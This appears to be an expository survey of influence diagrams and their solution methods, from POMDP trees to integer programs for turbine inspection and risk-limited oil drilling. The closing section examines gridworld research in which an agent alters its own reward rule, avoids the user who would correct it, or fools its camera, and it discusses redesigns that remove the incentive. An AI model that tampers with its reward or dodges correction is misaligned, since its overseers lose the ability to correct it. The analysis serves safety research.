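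Diagrams can't merge values that differ, however. In the worst case, with 12 variables, the diagram method was still about 20 times slower than the standard algorithm. The manufacturing problems were large, but as of 1999 nobody had tried either method on a real-world problem.

When the exact solution is too large, a program can approximate it by merging leaves whose values are close. In a worst-case problem with ten variables, a small amount of merging cut the time by a factor of 50 and caused an average error of 0.5%. *APRICODD*, by St-Aubin, Hoey and Boutilier, does the same with decision diagrams, shrinking the value function during the calculation. A cruder method ignores the less important penalties from the start. If the analyst counts only the coffee penalty, the robot's problem has 20 states, but the resulting strategy never delivers mail or tidies the lab.

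### Trees for a hidden state

Boutilier and Poole extended the method to POMDPs in 1996. A value function over beliefs is the maximum of several linear functions, each given by a list of one number per state. With many variables, even one such list may be too long to write down. Boutilier and Poole store each list as a tree, so that states with the same number share a leaf.

In their example, a robot can cross the street to buy coffee for a user, or check whether the user wants any. The state specifies whether it is raining, whether the robot has an umbrella, whether the robot is wet, whether the user has coffee and whether the user wants coffee. These five yes-or-no variables give 32 states. Buying coffee costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.9, and the robot gets wet if it goes out in the rain without an umbrella. Checking costs 0.5, and the answer is "yes" with probability 0.8 if the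 user wants coffee and 0.1 if not.

The payoff depends on three of the variables and takes six values. The last three columns show the value of each action when it is the final action, including the payoffs before and after it.

| User wants coffee | User has coffee | Robot | Payoff | Buy, staying dry | Buy, in the rain without an umbrella | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Wet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
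| Yes | Yes | Dry | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Yes | No | Wet | −3 | −3.4 | −3.4 | −6.5 |
| Yes | No | Dry | −2 | −1.4 | −2.4 | −4.5 |
| No | Either | Wet | −1 | −3 | −3 | −2.5 |
| No | Either | Dry | 0 | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |

The umbrella makes no difference to a robot that is already wet. As a tree, the function for buying has 12 leaves and the function for checking has six, whereas the usual list has 32 numbers for each.

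A plan for two actions must also specify the second action for each possible observation. For example, one plan is to check first, then buy if the answer is "yes" and check again if it is "no". If the user wants coffee, the second action is buying with probability 0.8, so the program adds 0.8 times the tree for buying to 0.2 times the tree for checking. If the user doesn't want coffee, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9. The new tree again has 12 leaves.

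Suppose the robot is dry, has its umbrella, knows that the user has no coffee, and is unsure only whether the user wants some. The plan to check first is worth −2 − 0.5 + 0.8 × (−1.4) + 0.2 × (−4.5) = −4.52 if the user does, and −1.05 if not. Buying at once and then checking, which is the last action that loses the fewest points, is worth −0.3 and −1.5. Never buying is worth −7 and −1. So the robot should buy at once if the probability that the user wants coffee is above about 0.10, check first if it is between 0.02 and 0.10, and otherwise not buy at all. The range for checking first is narrow because the robot loses 2 points at each stage when the user wants coffee and has none, but only 1 point for a wasted trip.

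Trees make each linear function smaller but don't reduce the number of functions. The trees also become finer as the horizon lengthens, and Boutilier and Poole warn that they may reach the size of the state space, when building them can take more work than it saves. They suggest cutting branches that matter little. In the tree for buying, for example, the umbrella and the rain change the value by 1, so using the midpoint instead causes an error of at most 0.5. This halves the tree to six leaves, and coarser trees may also allow more plans to be pruned. Their paper proposes this but reports no experiments.

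### Two traditions

The method combines two lines of work that define states differently. In the longer draft of their paper, Boutilier and Poole explain that in operations research, the states of a POMDP describe only the system. Actions and observations come from outside, and an observation changes the probabilities of the states. In the tradition of Bayesian networks and influence diagrams, actions and observations are variables in one large joint state, and an observation rules out every joint state that contradicts it.

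Influence diagrams described systems compactly, but solving them still meant tracking every history. POMDP algorithms avoided this by using beliefs, but they needed a number for every state, which limited them in the mid-1990s to problems with tens of states. Boutilier and Poole combined the compact tables of influence diagrams with the beliefs of POMDPs.

### How much AI owes to influence diagrams

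When *Decision Analysis* reprinted Howard and Matheson's report in 2005, it also asked researchers in artificial intelligence how the report had influenced their field. In *The Influence of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence*, Boutilier (2005) credits it with a "substantial impact", because influence diagrams became an important model for decisions under uncertainty in AI and had less direct effects that he considers no less important. The work he cites includes decision theory in expert systems, factored MDPs and influence diagrams for several agents.

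Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives*, judges that the diagrams had "only mild influence" on research into automated reasoning. He attributes the usefulness of graphical models to four features:

- They represent probabilities in separate modules.
- There are systematic methods for constructing them.
- They show independencies explicitly.
- They allow efficient inference.

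In Pearl's view, the original influence diagrams lacked a formal basis for these features. Bayesian networks became the focus of research because they were defined by these features from the start.

D-separation and Shachter's algorithm both came after Howard and Matheson's report, which supports Pearl's view of the last two features. But the report was also hard to obtain, and that, rather than foundations, may explain part of its mild influence.

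The office robot's two-slice diagram and tables come from Bayesian networks, which Dean and Kanazawa applied to processes over time in 1989. The idea of representing the action and the payoff as nodes comes from influence diagrams, and Boutilier and colleagues also adopt the names "decision node" and "value node". But they remark in their survey that influence diagrams had no theory of plan construction. The methods that solve the robot's problem come from dynamic programming and AI planning.

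I think Pearl is right about inference, but "mild" is too weak for planning and decision-making, which Boutilier had in mind. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, who worked on both subjects, wrote in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* that belief networks and influence diagrams had together revived AI researchers' interest in probability and decision analysis.

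## A turbine to inspect: diagrams solved by integer programming

A turbine wears out with use, and so does the sensor that monitors it. The operator sees rough estimates of the condition of both, chooses whether to inspect one of them, and then chooses how much maintenance to do. The operator may also have a fixed budget or a limit on the probability of a bad outcome. Most of the methods described so far fail under such limits because they solve for one decision at a time, while the money or risk allowed for one decision depends on the others.

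A different approach is to write the whole diagram as linear equations and inequalities and pass them to a solver, a general-purpose program for such problems. If some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, the problem is called a mixed-integer linear program. Hankimaa and colleagues cite an estimate that better hardware and software together made such solvers about two trillion times faster between the early 1990s and the mid-2010s. The approach is easiest to see in a Markov decision process, where none of the unknowns has to be a whole number.

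### A linear program for the machine

The unknowns in the linear program are probabilities. Write μᵗ(s) for the probability that the machine is in state s at stage t, μᵗ(s, a) for the probability that it is in state s and the owner picks action a, and μᵗ(s, a, s′) for the probability that the next state is then s′. The program that Parmentier and colleagues start from is, in this notation,

$$\max_{\mu\ge 0}\ \sum_{t}\sum_{s,a}\mu^t(s,a)\,R(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}$$

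$$\mu^1(s_0)=1,\qquad \mu^t(s)=\sum_a\mu^t(s,a)$$

$$\mu^t(s,a,s')=P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mu^t(s,a),\qquad \mu^{t+1}(s')=\sum_{s,a}\mu^t(s,a,s')$$

The first constraint starts the process in a known state s₀. The second requires the owner to pick an action in every state. The third makes the next state follow the transition table. The fourth sets the probability of being in s′ at the next stage to the total probability of all the ways of getting there. Every constraint is linear because the transition probabilities are known numbers.

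For the machine that starts in good condition, the solution is:

| Stage | Good, run | Good, repair | Bad, run | Bad, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |

The expected payoff is 10 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.79) − 3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.21 = 24.42, the same value the Bellman updates gave. The policy gives the probability of each action in a state, which is the joint probability of the state and the action divided by the probability of the state. At stage 2 the machine is bad with probability 0.3, and the joint probability that it is bad and the owner repairs it is also 0.3, so the owner repairs a bad machine with probability 0.3 / 0.3 = 1.

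The constraints also allow a solution that divides a state's probability between running and repairing, which describes an owner who randomises. The program doesn't need whole-number variables to exclude such solutions. Everything the constraints allow corresponds to a strategy that looks only at the present state, and randomising cannot beat the best deterministic strategy, so the maximum is correct either way. (Parmentier and colleagues print the whole-number restriction on the probabilities themselves, which is probably a slip, since a machine that is bad with probability 0.3 would violate it.)

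### One distribution for each cluster

Parmentier and colleagues extend this program to any influence diagram. The unknowns become distributions on clusters of variables, which they arrange in a rooted junction tree. As in the definition of treewidth, the clusters that contain any one variable must be connected. The cluster nearest the root that contains a variable must also contain all of that variable's parents. For the pig breeder without records, the tree is almost a single line. The last variable in each cluster is the new one, and the clusters for the payoffs branch off to the side.

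```
[H1] -> [H1 T1] -> [H1 T1 D1] -> [H1 D1 H2] -> [H2 T2] -> [H2 T2 D2] -> ...
```

Each month adds clusters with 4, 8 and 8 entries, so the program grows in proportion to the number of months. There are four kinds of constraints:

- The probabilities in each cluster are non-negative and add up to 1.
- Neighbouring clusters agree on the variables they share.
- A new chance variable follows its probability table.
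- A new decision follows its policy.

Parmentier and colleagues prove that any cluster distributions satisfying all four come from a strategy for the original diagram, so the program doesn't need an explicit joint distribution of all the variables.

The fourth kind causes the difficulty. Write h for the pig's health in some month, t for the test result, d for the injection decision and δ for the policy. The constraint is

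$$\mu(h,t,d)=\mu(h,t)\,\delta(d\mid t)$$

Both factors on the right are unknown, so the constraint isn't linear. This problem didn't arise for the machine because its owner sees the whole state, so any division of a state's probability between the actions is a possible policy. The breeder's cluster contains the pig's health, which the breeder can't see, so after a positive test the breeder must inject the same fraction of ill pigs as of healthy pigs.

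The remedy uses the fact that some optimal strategy is deterministic. If δ can only be 0 or 1, two linear inequalities replace the product:

$$\mu(h,t,d)\le b\,\delta(d\mid t),\qquad \mu(h,t,d)\ge\mu(h,t)-b\,\big(1-\delta(d\mid t)\big)$$

Here b is an upper bound on μ(h, t) that holds under every strategy. If δ is 0, the first inequality forces μ(h, t, d) to 0. If δ is 1, the second makes μ(h, t, d) at least μ(h, t), and the two must be equal because μ(h, t, d) is part of μ(h, t) and can't exceed it.

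A solver first solves the relaxed program, in which the yes-or-no variables may take any value between 0 and 1. Its optimal value is an upper bound on the true maximum. The solver then picks a variable with a fractional value, creates one branch with it fixed at 0 and another with it fixed at 1, solves the relaxed program for each, and repeats this on each branch. It abandons a branch when the branch's upper bound is below the value of a strategy it has already found. The solver's speed depends largely on how tight the upper bounds are.

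With b = 1 the bounds are loose. If the policy variables for injecting and not injecting after a positive test are both 0.5, the inequalities allow a solution in which every ill pig gets an injection and no healthy pig does. Parmentier and colleagues prove that the relaxed program then has the same value as a diagram in which the decision maker sees every variable in the decision's cluster. For the pig, this value is 746 kroner, the same as for a breeder who knows the pig's present health, while the true maximum is 727 kroner.

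Valid cuts tighten the bound. These are extra constraints that every real strategy satisfies but some relaxed solutions violate. Suppose a pig was healthy last month and had no injection, and this month's test is positive. The probability that it is now ill is (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 2/3, whatever strategy the breeder follows. The program can impose this probability as a linear constraint if the clusters also include last month's health and injection. Given these and this month's test result, the choice to inject carries no further information about the pig's present health. A d-separation test on the diagram, with one extra parent added to each decision to represent its policy, finds all the probabilities that do not depend on the strategy. For the pig, the cuts lower the relaxed value to 732, which is the expected value when the breeder knows last month's health.

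In a soluble diagram, the relaxed program with these cuts is exact for a suitable tree, so an ordinary linear program finds the maximum expected utility. In other diagrams, the relaxed program can also allow distributions that no strategy can produce, because the feasible solutions of a linear program form a convex set. For the two colleagues who can't see each other's choice, for example, it allows an even mixture of (0,0) and (1,1). The maximum in that example is still 3, which is correct, but in other cases it can be too high.

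The numerical tests used two diagrams that are not soluble. In one, Bob and Alice bet a coin on a daily game of chess. Each day Bob sees Alice's demeanour, but not her confidence, and then accepts or declines. The other is a POMDP in which each action depends only on the latest observation. Each problem had 20 stages, and the smallest versions had about 10⁴⁸ strategies. The table gives averages over ten random instances of that size.

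| | Chess | Limited-memory POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the relaxed value and the best strategy, without cuts | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| The same with cuts and tighter bounds b | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Time without cuts | 299 s | 563 s |
| Time with cuts and tighter bounds | 57 s | 71 s |
| Improvement over single policy updating | 0.02% | 4.15% |

In the chess problem, single policy updating had already come close to the best strategy, and the integer program mainly proved this. In the POMDP, the integer program found clearly better strategies than single policy updating. In the largest POMDPs, with about 10²⁰⁰ strategies, the solver didn't finish within an hour, but it showed that its best strategy was within about 4% of the optimum. Without the cuts or the tighter bounds, the remaining gap was 10%.

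### One variable for each path

*Decision programming for mixed-integer multi-stage optimization under uncertainty* (Salo, Andelmin and Oliveira, 2022) presents Decision Programming, a method whose unknowns are the probabilities of paths. A path gives a state to every chance and decision node, and the method doesn't use clusters. The wildcatter with one test has 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 paths. The path with dry land, a test, a closed pattern and drilling has a payoff of −80. Its probability is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 if the wildcatter's strategy is to test and then drill after a closed pattern, and zero under any other strategy.

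In general, let p(s) be the product of the chance probabilities along path s, U(s) the total payoff, π(s) the unknown probability, and z a yes-or-no variable for each alternative in each state of knowledge. The program is

$$\max\ \sum_{s}\pi(s)\,U(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\pi(s)\le p(s)$$

$$\pi(s)\le z\big(s_d\mid s_{\mathrm{pa}(d)}\big)\ \ \text{for every decision } d,\qquad \sum_{s_d}z\big(s_d\mid s_{\mathrm{pa}(d)}\big)=1$$

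A path can have positive probability only if the strategy makes every choice along it. For these paths, the maximisation raises π(s) to p(s), as long as no payoff is negative. With negative payoffs, the solver could increase the objective by setting π(s) to zero on paths that lose money. Salo and colleagues therefore first rescale the utilities to make them all non-negative, which doesn't change the best strategy.

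The method also works for limited-memory diagrams. In one example, two people each decide whether to reinforce a structure under an uncertain load, and each sees only the report from their own measurement.

The drawback of this method is the number of paths. The pig problem with n injection decisions has 2³ⁿ⁺¹ paths, which is 1,024 for three decisions and about 137 billion for twelve. *Decision Programming for Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty* (2019), the preprint of the article, already acknowledged that the method suffers from this "curse of dimensionality".

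Hankimaa and colleagues later tightened the program. They wrote π(s) as p(s) times a variable between 0 and 1, and combined the constraints for all the paths that share a choice. On 50 random pig problems with five decisions, the median relaxed value fell from 26 to 1.2 times the true maximum. Solution times still grew exponentially, but they were similar for the pig problem and for a version of the load problem with several measurements, even though the load problem has a larger treewidth, which usually slows methods that work with clusters.

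### Inspecting the turbine

Terho and colleagues adapted the turbine problem from an earlier study of inspection and maintenance. The problem has nine chance variables that describe the system and two decisions with three alternatives each.

| Variable | Parents in the diagram |
|---|---|
| Environment | None |
| Hours of use | None |
| Sensor's true condition | Hours of use |
| Turbine's true condition | Hours of use, environment |
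| Estimate of the sensor's condition | Both true conditions |
| Estimate of the turbine's condition | Turbine's true condition, sensor estimate |
| **Inspect?** Neither, sensor or turbine | Hours of use, both estimates |
| Sensor reading after the inspection | Inspection, sensor's true condition, sensor estimate |
| Turbine reading after the inspection | Inspection, turbine's true condition, turbine estimate, sensor reading |
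| **Maintain?** Not at all, level 1 or level 2 | Hours of use, both readings |
| Turbine flow | Maintenance, turbine's true condition, environment |

The payoff is the value of the flow minus the costs of inspection and maintenance. If the operator inspects nothing, the two readings repeat the estimates, so the maintenance decision doesn't need separate arcs from the estimates.

All nine chance variables are continuous, but the methods need a finite number of states. Terho and colleagues divide each variable's range into K equal intervals. A larger K describes the turbine more accurately but increases the number of paths, which is 9 × K⁹. Two intervals give 4,608 paths, and six give about 91 million.

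Their reformulation relies on the operator being unable to react to something unseen. Four of the chance variables (the environment, the two true conditions and the flow) have no arrow into a decision. If two paths differ only in these variables, any strategy that allows one also allows the other, so they can share one variable, which is 1 if the strategy allows them and 0 if not. Its weight in the objective is the sum of probability times payoff over its paths, which the program calculates before the solver starts. With six intervals, each variable stands for 6⁴ = 1,296 paths, and 91 million path variables become about 70,000.

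In the wildcatter's problem, oil is the only unseen variable, so summing over it reduces 36 paths to 12 combinations of test, pattern and drilling. Testing, seeing a closed pattern and drilling has the weight 0.05 × (−80) + 0.09 × 40 + 0.10 × 190 = 18.6. Drilling after an open pattern adds 8, and not drilling after a diffuse pattern subtracts 4.1, which gives the familiar 22.5. Ordinary variable elimination also starts by summing over hidden variables, but here a solver then chooses all the policies together, so limits can apply across them.

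Terho and colleagues also add constraints that allow at most one combination of decisions to be active for each combination of observed chance outcomes. A deterministic strategy satisfies these constraints because it fixes what the operator does in each case, and adding them tightens the relaxed program.

They tested three programs on 50 random instances for each number of intervals, with a limit of one hour and 16 gigabytes of memory. The probabilities were random but followed common sense, so a turbine with few hours of use was probably in good condition. With the solver's default settings, the average times in seconds were:

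| Intervals per chance variable | Reformulated program | Junction tree program | Decision Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 42 | Out of memory |
| 4 | 49 | 758, for the 10 of 50 it solved | Out of memory |
| 5 | 303 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| 6 | 1,111 | Out of memory | Out of memory |

The reformulated program solved every instance. Its advantage is its smaller size, since the junction tree program has about a million variables and a million constraints with six intervals. The junction tree program gives the tightest upper bounds of the three programs, but it has so many constraints that the solver takes too long to calculate them. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers switched off the solver's own simplifications and search heuristics. The reformulated program became faster, taking 322 seconds with six intervals, while the junction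 tree program solved only 8 of the 50 instances with three intervals.

Six intervals are still a coarse description of a quantity such as hours of use. Each additional interval makes the calculation take several times longer, so the method makes more problems solvable, but modelers still have to simplify them.

### Six, seven and eight tests for the wildcatter

The turbine problem has few variables with many states. Terho and colleagues also tested the opposite case, in which a wildcatter can order any of several geological tests. The wildcatter chooses all the tests at the outset, as someone with little time before drilling would have to, so their order doesn't have to be decided. The table gives average times in seconds, again with default settings and 50 random instances per row.

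| Tests available | Reformulated program | Junction tree program | Decision Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 | 48 | 272 |
| 6 | 10 | 804 | 1,878 |
| 7 | 107 | None solved in an hour | None solved in an hour |
| 8 | Out of memory | None solved in an hour | None solved in an hour |

With eight tests, even the reformulated program needs more than 30 million variables. The oil and the geology of the site are the only hidden chance variables, so each variable in the program replaces just nine paths.

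With six tests, the junction tree approach took 804 seconds, but the solver needed only about 8 of them. The rest went into building the program. Faster code for building it could narrow the gap with Decision Programming, which spent most of its time in the solver.

### Budgets and limits on risk

So far, the integer program has only given the same answer as other exact methods, sometimes faster. It can also include constraints that connect different parts of a diagram. For example, the wildcatter's bank might insist that the probability of drilling a dry hole not exceed 0.15.

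| Strategy | Expected gain | Probability of a dry hole | Average of the worst 20% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither test nor drill | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test, drill only if closed | 11 | 0.05 | −27.5 |
| Test, drill if closed or open | 22.5 | 0.20 | −80 |
| Drill without testing | 20 | 0.50 | −70 |

The limit rules out the strategy that was best without it, and the best remaining deterministic strategy is to drill only after a closed pattern. Variable elimination can't find this strategy. When the algorithm chooses what to do after an open pattern, drilling is profitable, but whether the bank allows it depends on what the wildcatter would do after a closed pattern, which belongs to a different branch of the problem. Salo and colleagues point out that shared budgets and risk measures break dynamic programming in this way.

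In a path program, the limit is one more linear constraint, since the probability of a dry hole is a sum of path probabilities. A budget can be enforced the same way, by requiring the paths that exceed it to have zero probability. Logical rules, such as a limit of two injections for each pig, can be enforced this way too. In a study of preventive treatment for heart disease, Hankimaa and colleagues include a rule that the doctor cannot order the same test twice. An earlier analysis compared six fixed sequences of tests and treatment, whereas their integer program chooses the sequence and the treatment thresholds together.

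Two older results no longer hold under limits of this kind. The first is that randomising never helps. A wildcatter who always drills after a closed pattern, and drills after an open one with probability 2/3, meets the bank's limit exactly and has an expected gain of 18.7, compared with 11 for the best deterministic strategy within the limit. The programs described here consider only deterministic strategies, so they would return 11.

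The second is that nonrequisite arcs are useless. Terho and colleagues warn that these arcs may matter under a risk limit. If the owner of the machine may repair it only once in ten stages, the best action for a bad machine depends on whether that repair is still available, so the owner has to remember whether it has been used. Without the limit, only the present state matters.

Conditional value-at-risk, a common measure of risk, is the average payoff over the worst share α of outcomes. The last column of the table gives it for α = 0.2. A wildcatter who maximises this measure alone never drills, so it is often more useful as a constraint. To calculate the measure, the program adds a threshold and yes-or-no variables that mark which payoffs lie below the threshold. It then counts all the probability below the threshold and enough of the probability at the threshold to reach α.

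When the solver maximises expected utility, activating every path that the strategy allows increases the objective. When it maximises the average of the worst outcomes, leaving the worst paths inactive would increase the objective, so Terho and colleagues require exactly one active combination of decisions for each set of observed outcomes, instead of at most one.

The junction tree program also has difficulty with risk because it keeps the payoffs in separate clusters. To compute expected utility, it can add their averages. But the risk of a low total depends on whether the bad payoffs occur together, which separate clusters don't record. In *Risk-averse decision strategies for influence diagrams using rooted junction trees*, Herrala, Terho and Oliveira solve this by merging all the payoffs into one value node, or by reshaping the tree so that one cluster contains all the variables in a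 limit. Either change gives up the saving from keeping payoffs separate. In the pig problem, the clusters then grow every month, because each injection has to stay in them until the sale. Even so, on risk-averse pig problems with up to five periods, the junction tree program was about a thousand times faster than Decision Programming on the larger instances.

The reformulated program does even better when the decision makers observe little. Terho and colleagues tested it on a plan to improve the water of Lake Tuusulanjärvi in Finland. The manager chooses how closely to monitor the water, sees the result, and decides how much clean water to let in. The objective was the average of the worst 20% of outcomes. With nine states per variable, the reformulated program took 1.1 seconds. The junction tree program solved 37 of the 50 instances, in 3,080 seconds on average. Decision Programming solved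 only one instance with five states and none with more. Only three variables in this problem count as observed (the two decisions and the monitoring result). With nine states, the reformulated program therefore has about 800 variables, while the junction tree program has about 200,000.

An analyst can apply several of these conditions to one diagram in turn. gamma-opt's Julia package *DecisionProgramming.jl* builds the program from the diagram and can solve the same diagram with different objectives. The analyst can also find the second-best strategy by adding a constraint that excludes the best one and solving again.

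### Problems that repeat

Terho and colleagues found no program that was fastest on every kind of problem, and they say analysts need better guidance on which to choose. Soluble diagrams without side constraints don't need an integer program, and Salo and colleagues note that single policy updating is faster for such diagrams than the junction tree program.

The junction tree program does better when the same pattern repeats over many stages. If the wildcatter orders tests one after another and sees each result before choosing the next, the number of policy variables grows exponentially, and the junction tree's tighter bounds more than make up for its size. The difference is much larger in POMDP-like problems. The smallest of Parmentier and colleagues' POMDPs had four observations and four actions at each of 20 stages. The reformulated program would need a variable for each of the 16²⁰ possible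 sequences of observations and actions, about 10²⁴. The junction tree's largest cluster has 576 entries, and a longer horizon adds clusters without enlarging them.

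## An agent that can change its own reward: incentives read from the graph

In the cases so far, an analyst was helping a decision maker and had tables to calculate with. Designers of AI systems often choose the payoff themselves, build a system that learns to increase it, and want to know beforehand what the best strategy would involve, even if they can't estimate any probabilities. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use influence diagrams for this in *Agent Incentives*. Because they ask what the system would have a reason to change, their arrows must represent causes, and they call such a graph a causal influence diagram.

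### A reward rule within reach

Reinforcement learning trains a system, the agent, by giving it numerical rewards. Designers usually model the agent's task as an MDP with a fixed reward rule. In practice the rule is often a program on a nearby computer, and a capable agent might find a way to alter it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study this possibility in a small grid, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at stage t is

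$$R_t=\Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t\times(\text{diamonds in the goal area})+\Theta^{\text{rock}}_t\times(\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

Each Θ is +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the rule starts out reversed and rewards rocks. If the agent walks over the user's tile, the user corrects both numbers. Two other tiles hold the numbers, and stepping on one flips the sign of the number it holds.

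Suppose there are three stages, one rock and one diamond. With its first action, the agent can step on the diamond number, visit the user or do neither. With its second, it can bring in the rock, the diamond or both. It receives a reward only at the last stage.

| Rule in force at the end | Rock only | Diamond only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial: rock +1, diamond −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Corrected by the user: rock −1, diamond +1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
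| Altered by the agent: both +1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The best strategy is to alter the rule and bring in both objects. It earns 2, although the user would score the result as 0. An optimal agent in the full grid does the same.

The diagram shows the problem without these numbers. It adds one chance node per stage to the MDP diagram to represent the reward rule in force at that stage.

```
(Θ1) ----------------> (Θ2) ----------------> (Θ3)
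 |                    ^ |                    ^ |
 v                   /  v                   /  v
<R1>      [A1] -----+  <R2>      [A2] -----+  <R3>
 ^         ^         \  ^         ^         \  ^
 |         |          v |         |          v |
(S1) ------+---------> (S2) ------+---------> (S3)
```

The drawing leaves out Θ\*, the rule the user intends, which influences every rule in force. It also leaves out the arrows from each state to the next rule. The designers hope that the agent will earn reward by moving objects, along the path A1 → S2 → R2. But the path A1 → Θ2 → R2, which runs through the rule, also leads to a reward. Altering the rule can therefore be an instrumental goal, something the agent brings about because it raises the reward.

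### Redesigns that remove the path

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 that an agent should judge future states by its current reward rule. In the diagram, Θ1 then has arrows to all three rewards, and Θ2 and Θ3 have arrows to none of them. Whether this removes the incentive to change the reward rule depends on how the agent predicts its own later actions.

Suppose the agent expects to follow whatever rule is in force later. The path A1 → Θ2 → A2 → S3 → R3 remains, because changing the rule changes what the agent will do. If the agent visits the user, it will later bring in the diamond, which today's rule scores at −1. So it avoids the user and brings in the rock.

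Suppose instead that the agent plans as if all its later actions would follow the current rule. No path then runs from A1 through Θ2 to a reward, so the agent has no reason to protect or alter the rule. In the grid, the user stands on the direct route to the objects. The agent takes that route, the user corrects the rule, and the agent gathers diamonds. If the user stood out of the way, this agent would keep gathering rocks, because it has no reason to seek a correction.

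| What the agent maximises | Path from A1 through Θ2 to a reward | Behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Reward under each stage's own rule | A1 → Θ2 → R2 | Alters the rule, collects everything |
| Reward under today's rule, expecting later rules to guide later actions | A1 → Θ2 → A2 → S3 → R3 | Avoids the user, collects rocks |
| Reward under today's rule, ignoring later changes | None | Passes the user, collects diamonds |

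The result in the last row requires two arrows to be absent. The rule must not affect the state, and the reward must depend only on the state, not on which rule is in force at the time. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give a case where the rule does affect the state. If others can read the agent's rule, the agent may want to change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

Another design makes the reward depend directly on the intended rule Θ\*, which no action can influence, and lets the agent learn about Θ\* from the user. This agent visits the user as soon as possible. Its only reason to influence the user's feedback is to make it more informative, though it could do that by interrogating the user by force. The designer must also specify how feedback relates to intentions, because the agent never observes Θ\* and so can't learn the relationship from data.

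A similar problem arises when the agent can tamper with the reward rule's input. In a partially observable version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The remedy is to base the reward on the agent's belief state, which was also used to solve the robot's maze, because an agent that has taped a picture to its own lens still knows where the diamonds are. This works only if the reward program can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

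### Four tests on the graph

Everitt, Carey and colleagues give exact criteria for reading incentives from a diagram with one decision D. In the table, the reduced graph is the diagram without its nonrequisite arcs, which d-separation shows to be useless.

| Question about a variable X | The answer can be yes if and only if |
|---|---|
| Is X worth observing before the decision? | X is not downstream of D, and an arc X → D would be requisite |
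| Does every best policy respond to X? | The reduced graph has a directed path from X to D |
| Is X worth controlling? | The reduced graph has a directed path from X to a value node |
| Does the agent control X as a means to its payoff? | A directed path runs from D through X to a value node |

If the graph fails a test, no tables can create the incentive. Passing shows only that the incentive is possible, because some tables create it but the actual ones may not. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore use diagrams to rule out instrumental goals, never to establish them.

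**Observing.** The machine's case explained why a nonrequisite arc is useless. The converse is harder to prove, because a variable can be correlated with the payoff and still be useless to observe, like a coin that adds 1 to the payoff whatever the agent does. The proof therefore constructs tables in which X matters. Let X and Y be fair coins with values +1 and −1, and let the payoff be Y × D, so the agent must match Y. The agent can't see Y, but it can see C = X × Y, which shows only whether the coins agree. If the agent also sees X, it can choose D = X × C = Y and earn 1. If it sees only C, it learns nothing about Y and its expected payoff is 0. The general proof uses such coins along any open trail.

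An optimal decision reacts only to changes that reach a requisite observation, and the same coins show that it sometimes must react. In one example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race influences which school they attend, and the school influences their grades, but gender influences neither. The reduced graph contains the path race → school → prediction but no path from gender to the prediction, so it is possible that every optimal policy responds to race, but not to gender. Removing the school from the inputs removes the incentive to respond to race. By contrast, designers would want an agent to respond to a shutdown button.

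**Controlling.** The agent may choose a new probability table for X. If the reduced graph has no path from X to a payoff, a best policy that uses only requisite observations does equally well whatever table X has. If there is a path, suppose X is 0 unless someone intervenes and each later variable on the path copies the one before it. Setting X to 1 then raises the payoff from 0 to 1. If the path runs through D, control over X can instead restore an observation the agent needs.

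**Controlling as a means.** The last test combines two questions, whether X affects the payoff and whether the decision affects X. The formal condition is that, for every optimal policy and some alternative d,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_{X_d}\mid \mathrm{pa}(D)\big]\neq\mathbb{E}\big[U\mid \mathrm{pa}(D)\big]$$

Here U is the total payoff, and the subscript means that X takes the value it would have had under d, while the actual decision affects everything else as usual. If no path runs from D through X to a payoff, then either D cannot affect X or X cannot affect a payoff, so the two sides are equal. If there is such a path, the two sides differ in a model where each variable on the path copies the one before it.

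To apply the tests to the agent's first action, we fix the policy for A2, which turns A2 into a chance node. The table uses the redesign that ignores later changes to the rule, and assumes the agent knows today's rule.

| Variable | Can be worth observing | Can be worth controlling | Can be controlled as a means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's rule, Θ1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intended rule, Θ\* | Yes, but not after the redesign | Yes | No |
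| Next state, S2 | Comes after the action | Yes | Yes |
| Next rule, Θ2 | Comes after the action | Yes, but not after the redesign | Yes, but not after the redesign |

The entry for observing Θ\* explains why the redesigned agent doesn't seek out the user. It gains nothing from learning what the user wants.

In the small version, the last two columns measure different things. If the rule were what it would have been without the agent's interference, and the agent still brought in both objects, it would earn 0 instead of 2, so it controls Θ2 as a means to reward. Giving it direct control of Θ2 would add nothing, since it can already earn 2. If stepping on the tile reduced its reward by 0.5, direct control would add 0.5.

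The same approach works when the variable to protect is a person's opinions. A recommender system that earns reward for clicks can influence users' opinions, which influence what they click on. Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions, which removes the path to the reward through the changed opinions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) also removes a control incentive by cutting a variable's path to the reward.

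### More than one decision

Fixing the later policies gives an answer for one action at a time. Alternatively, the choice of a whole policy for an MDP can count as a single decision. When an agent optimises several decisions together, only the test for observing has a complete extension, the one by van Merwijk and colleagues for soluble diagrams. (In these diagrams, each decision in a suitable order has a best policy that doesn't depend on the earlier ones.)

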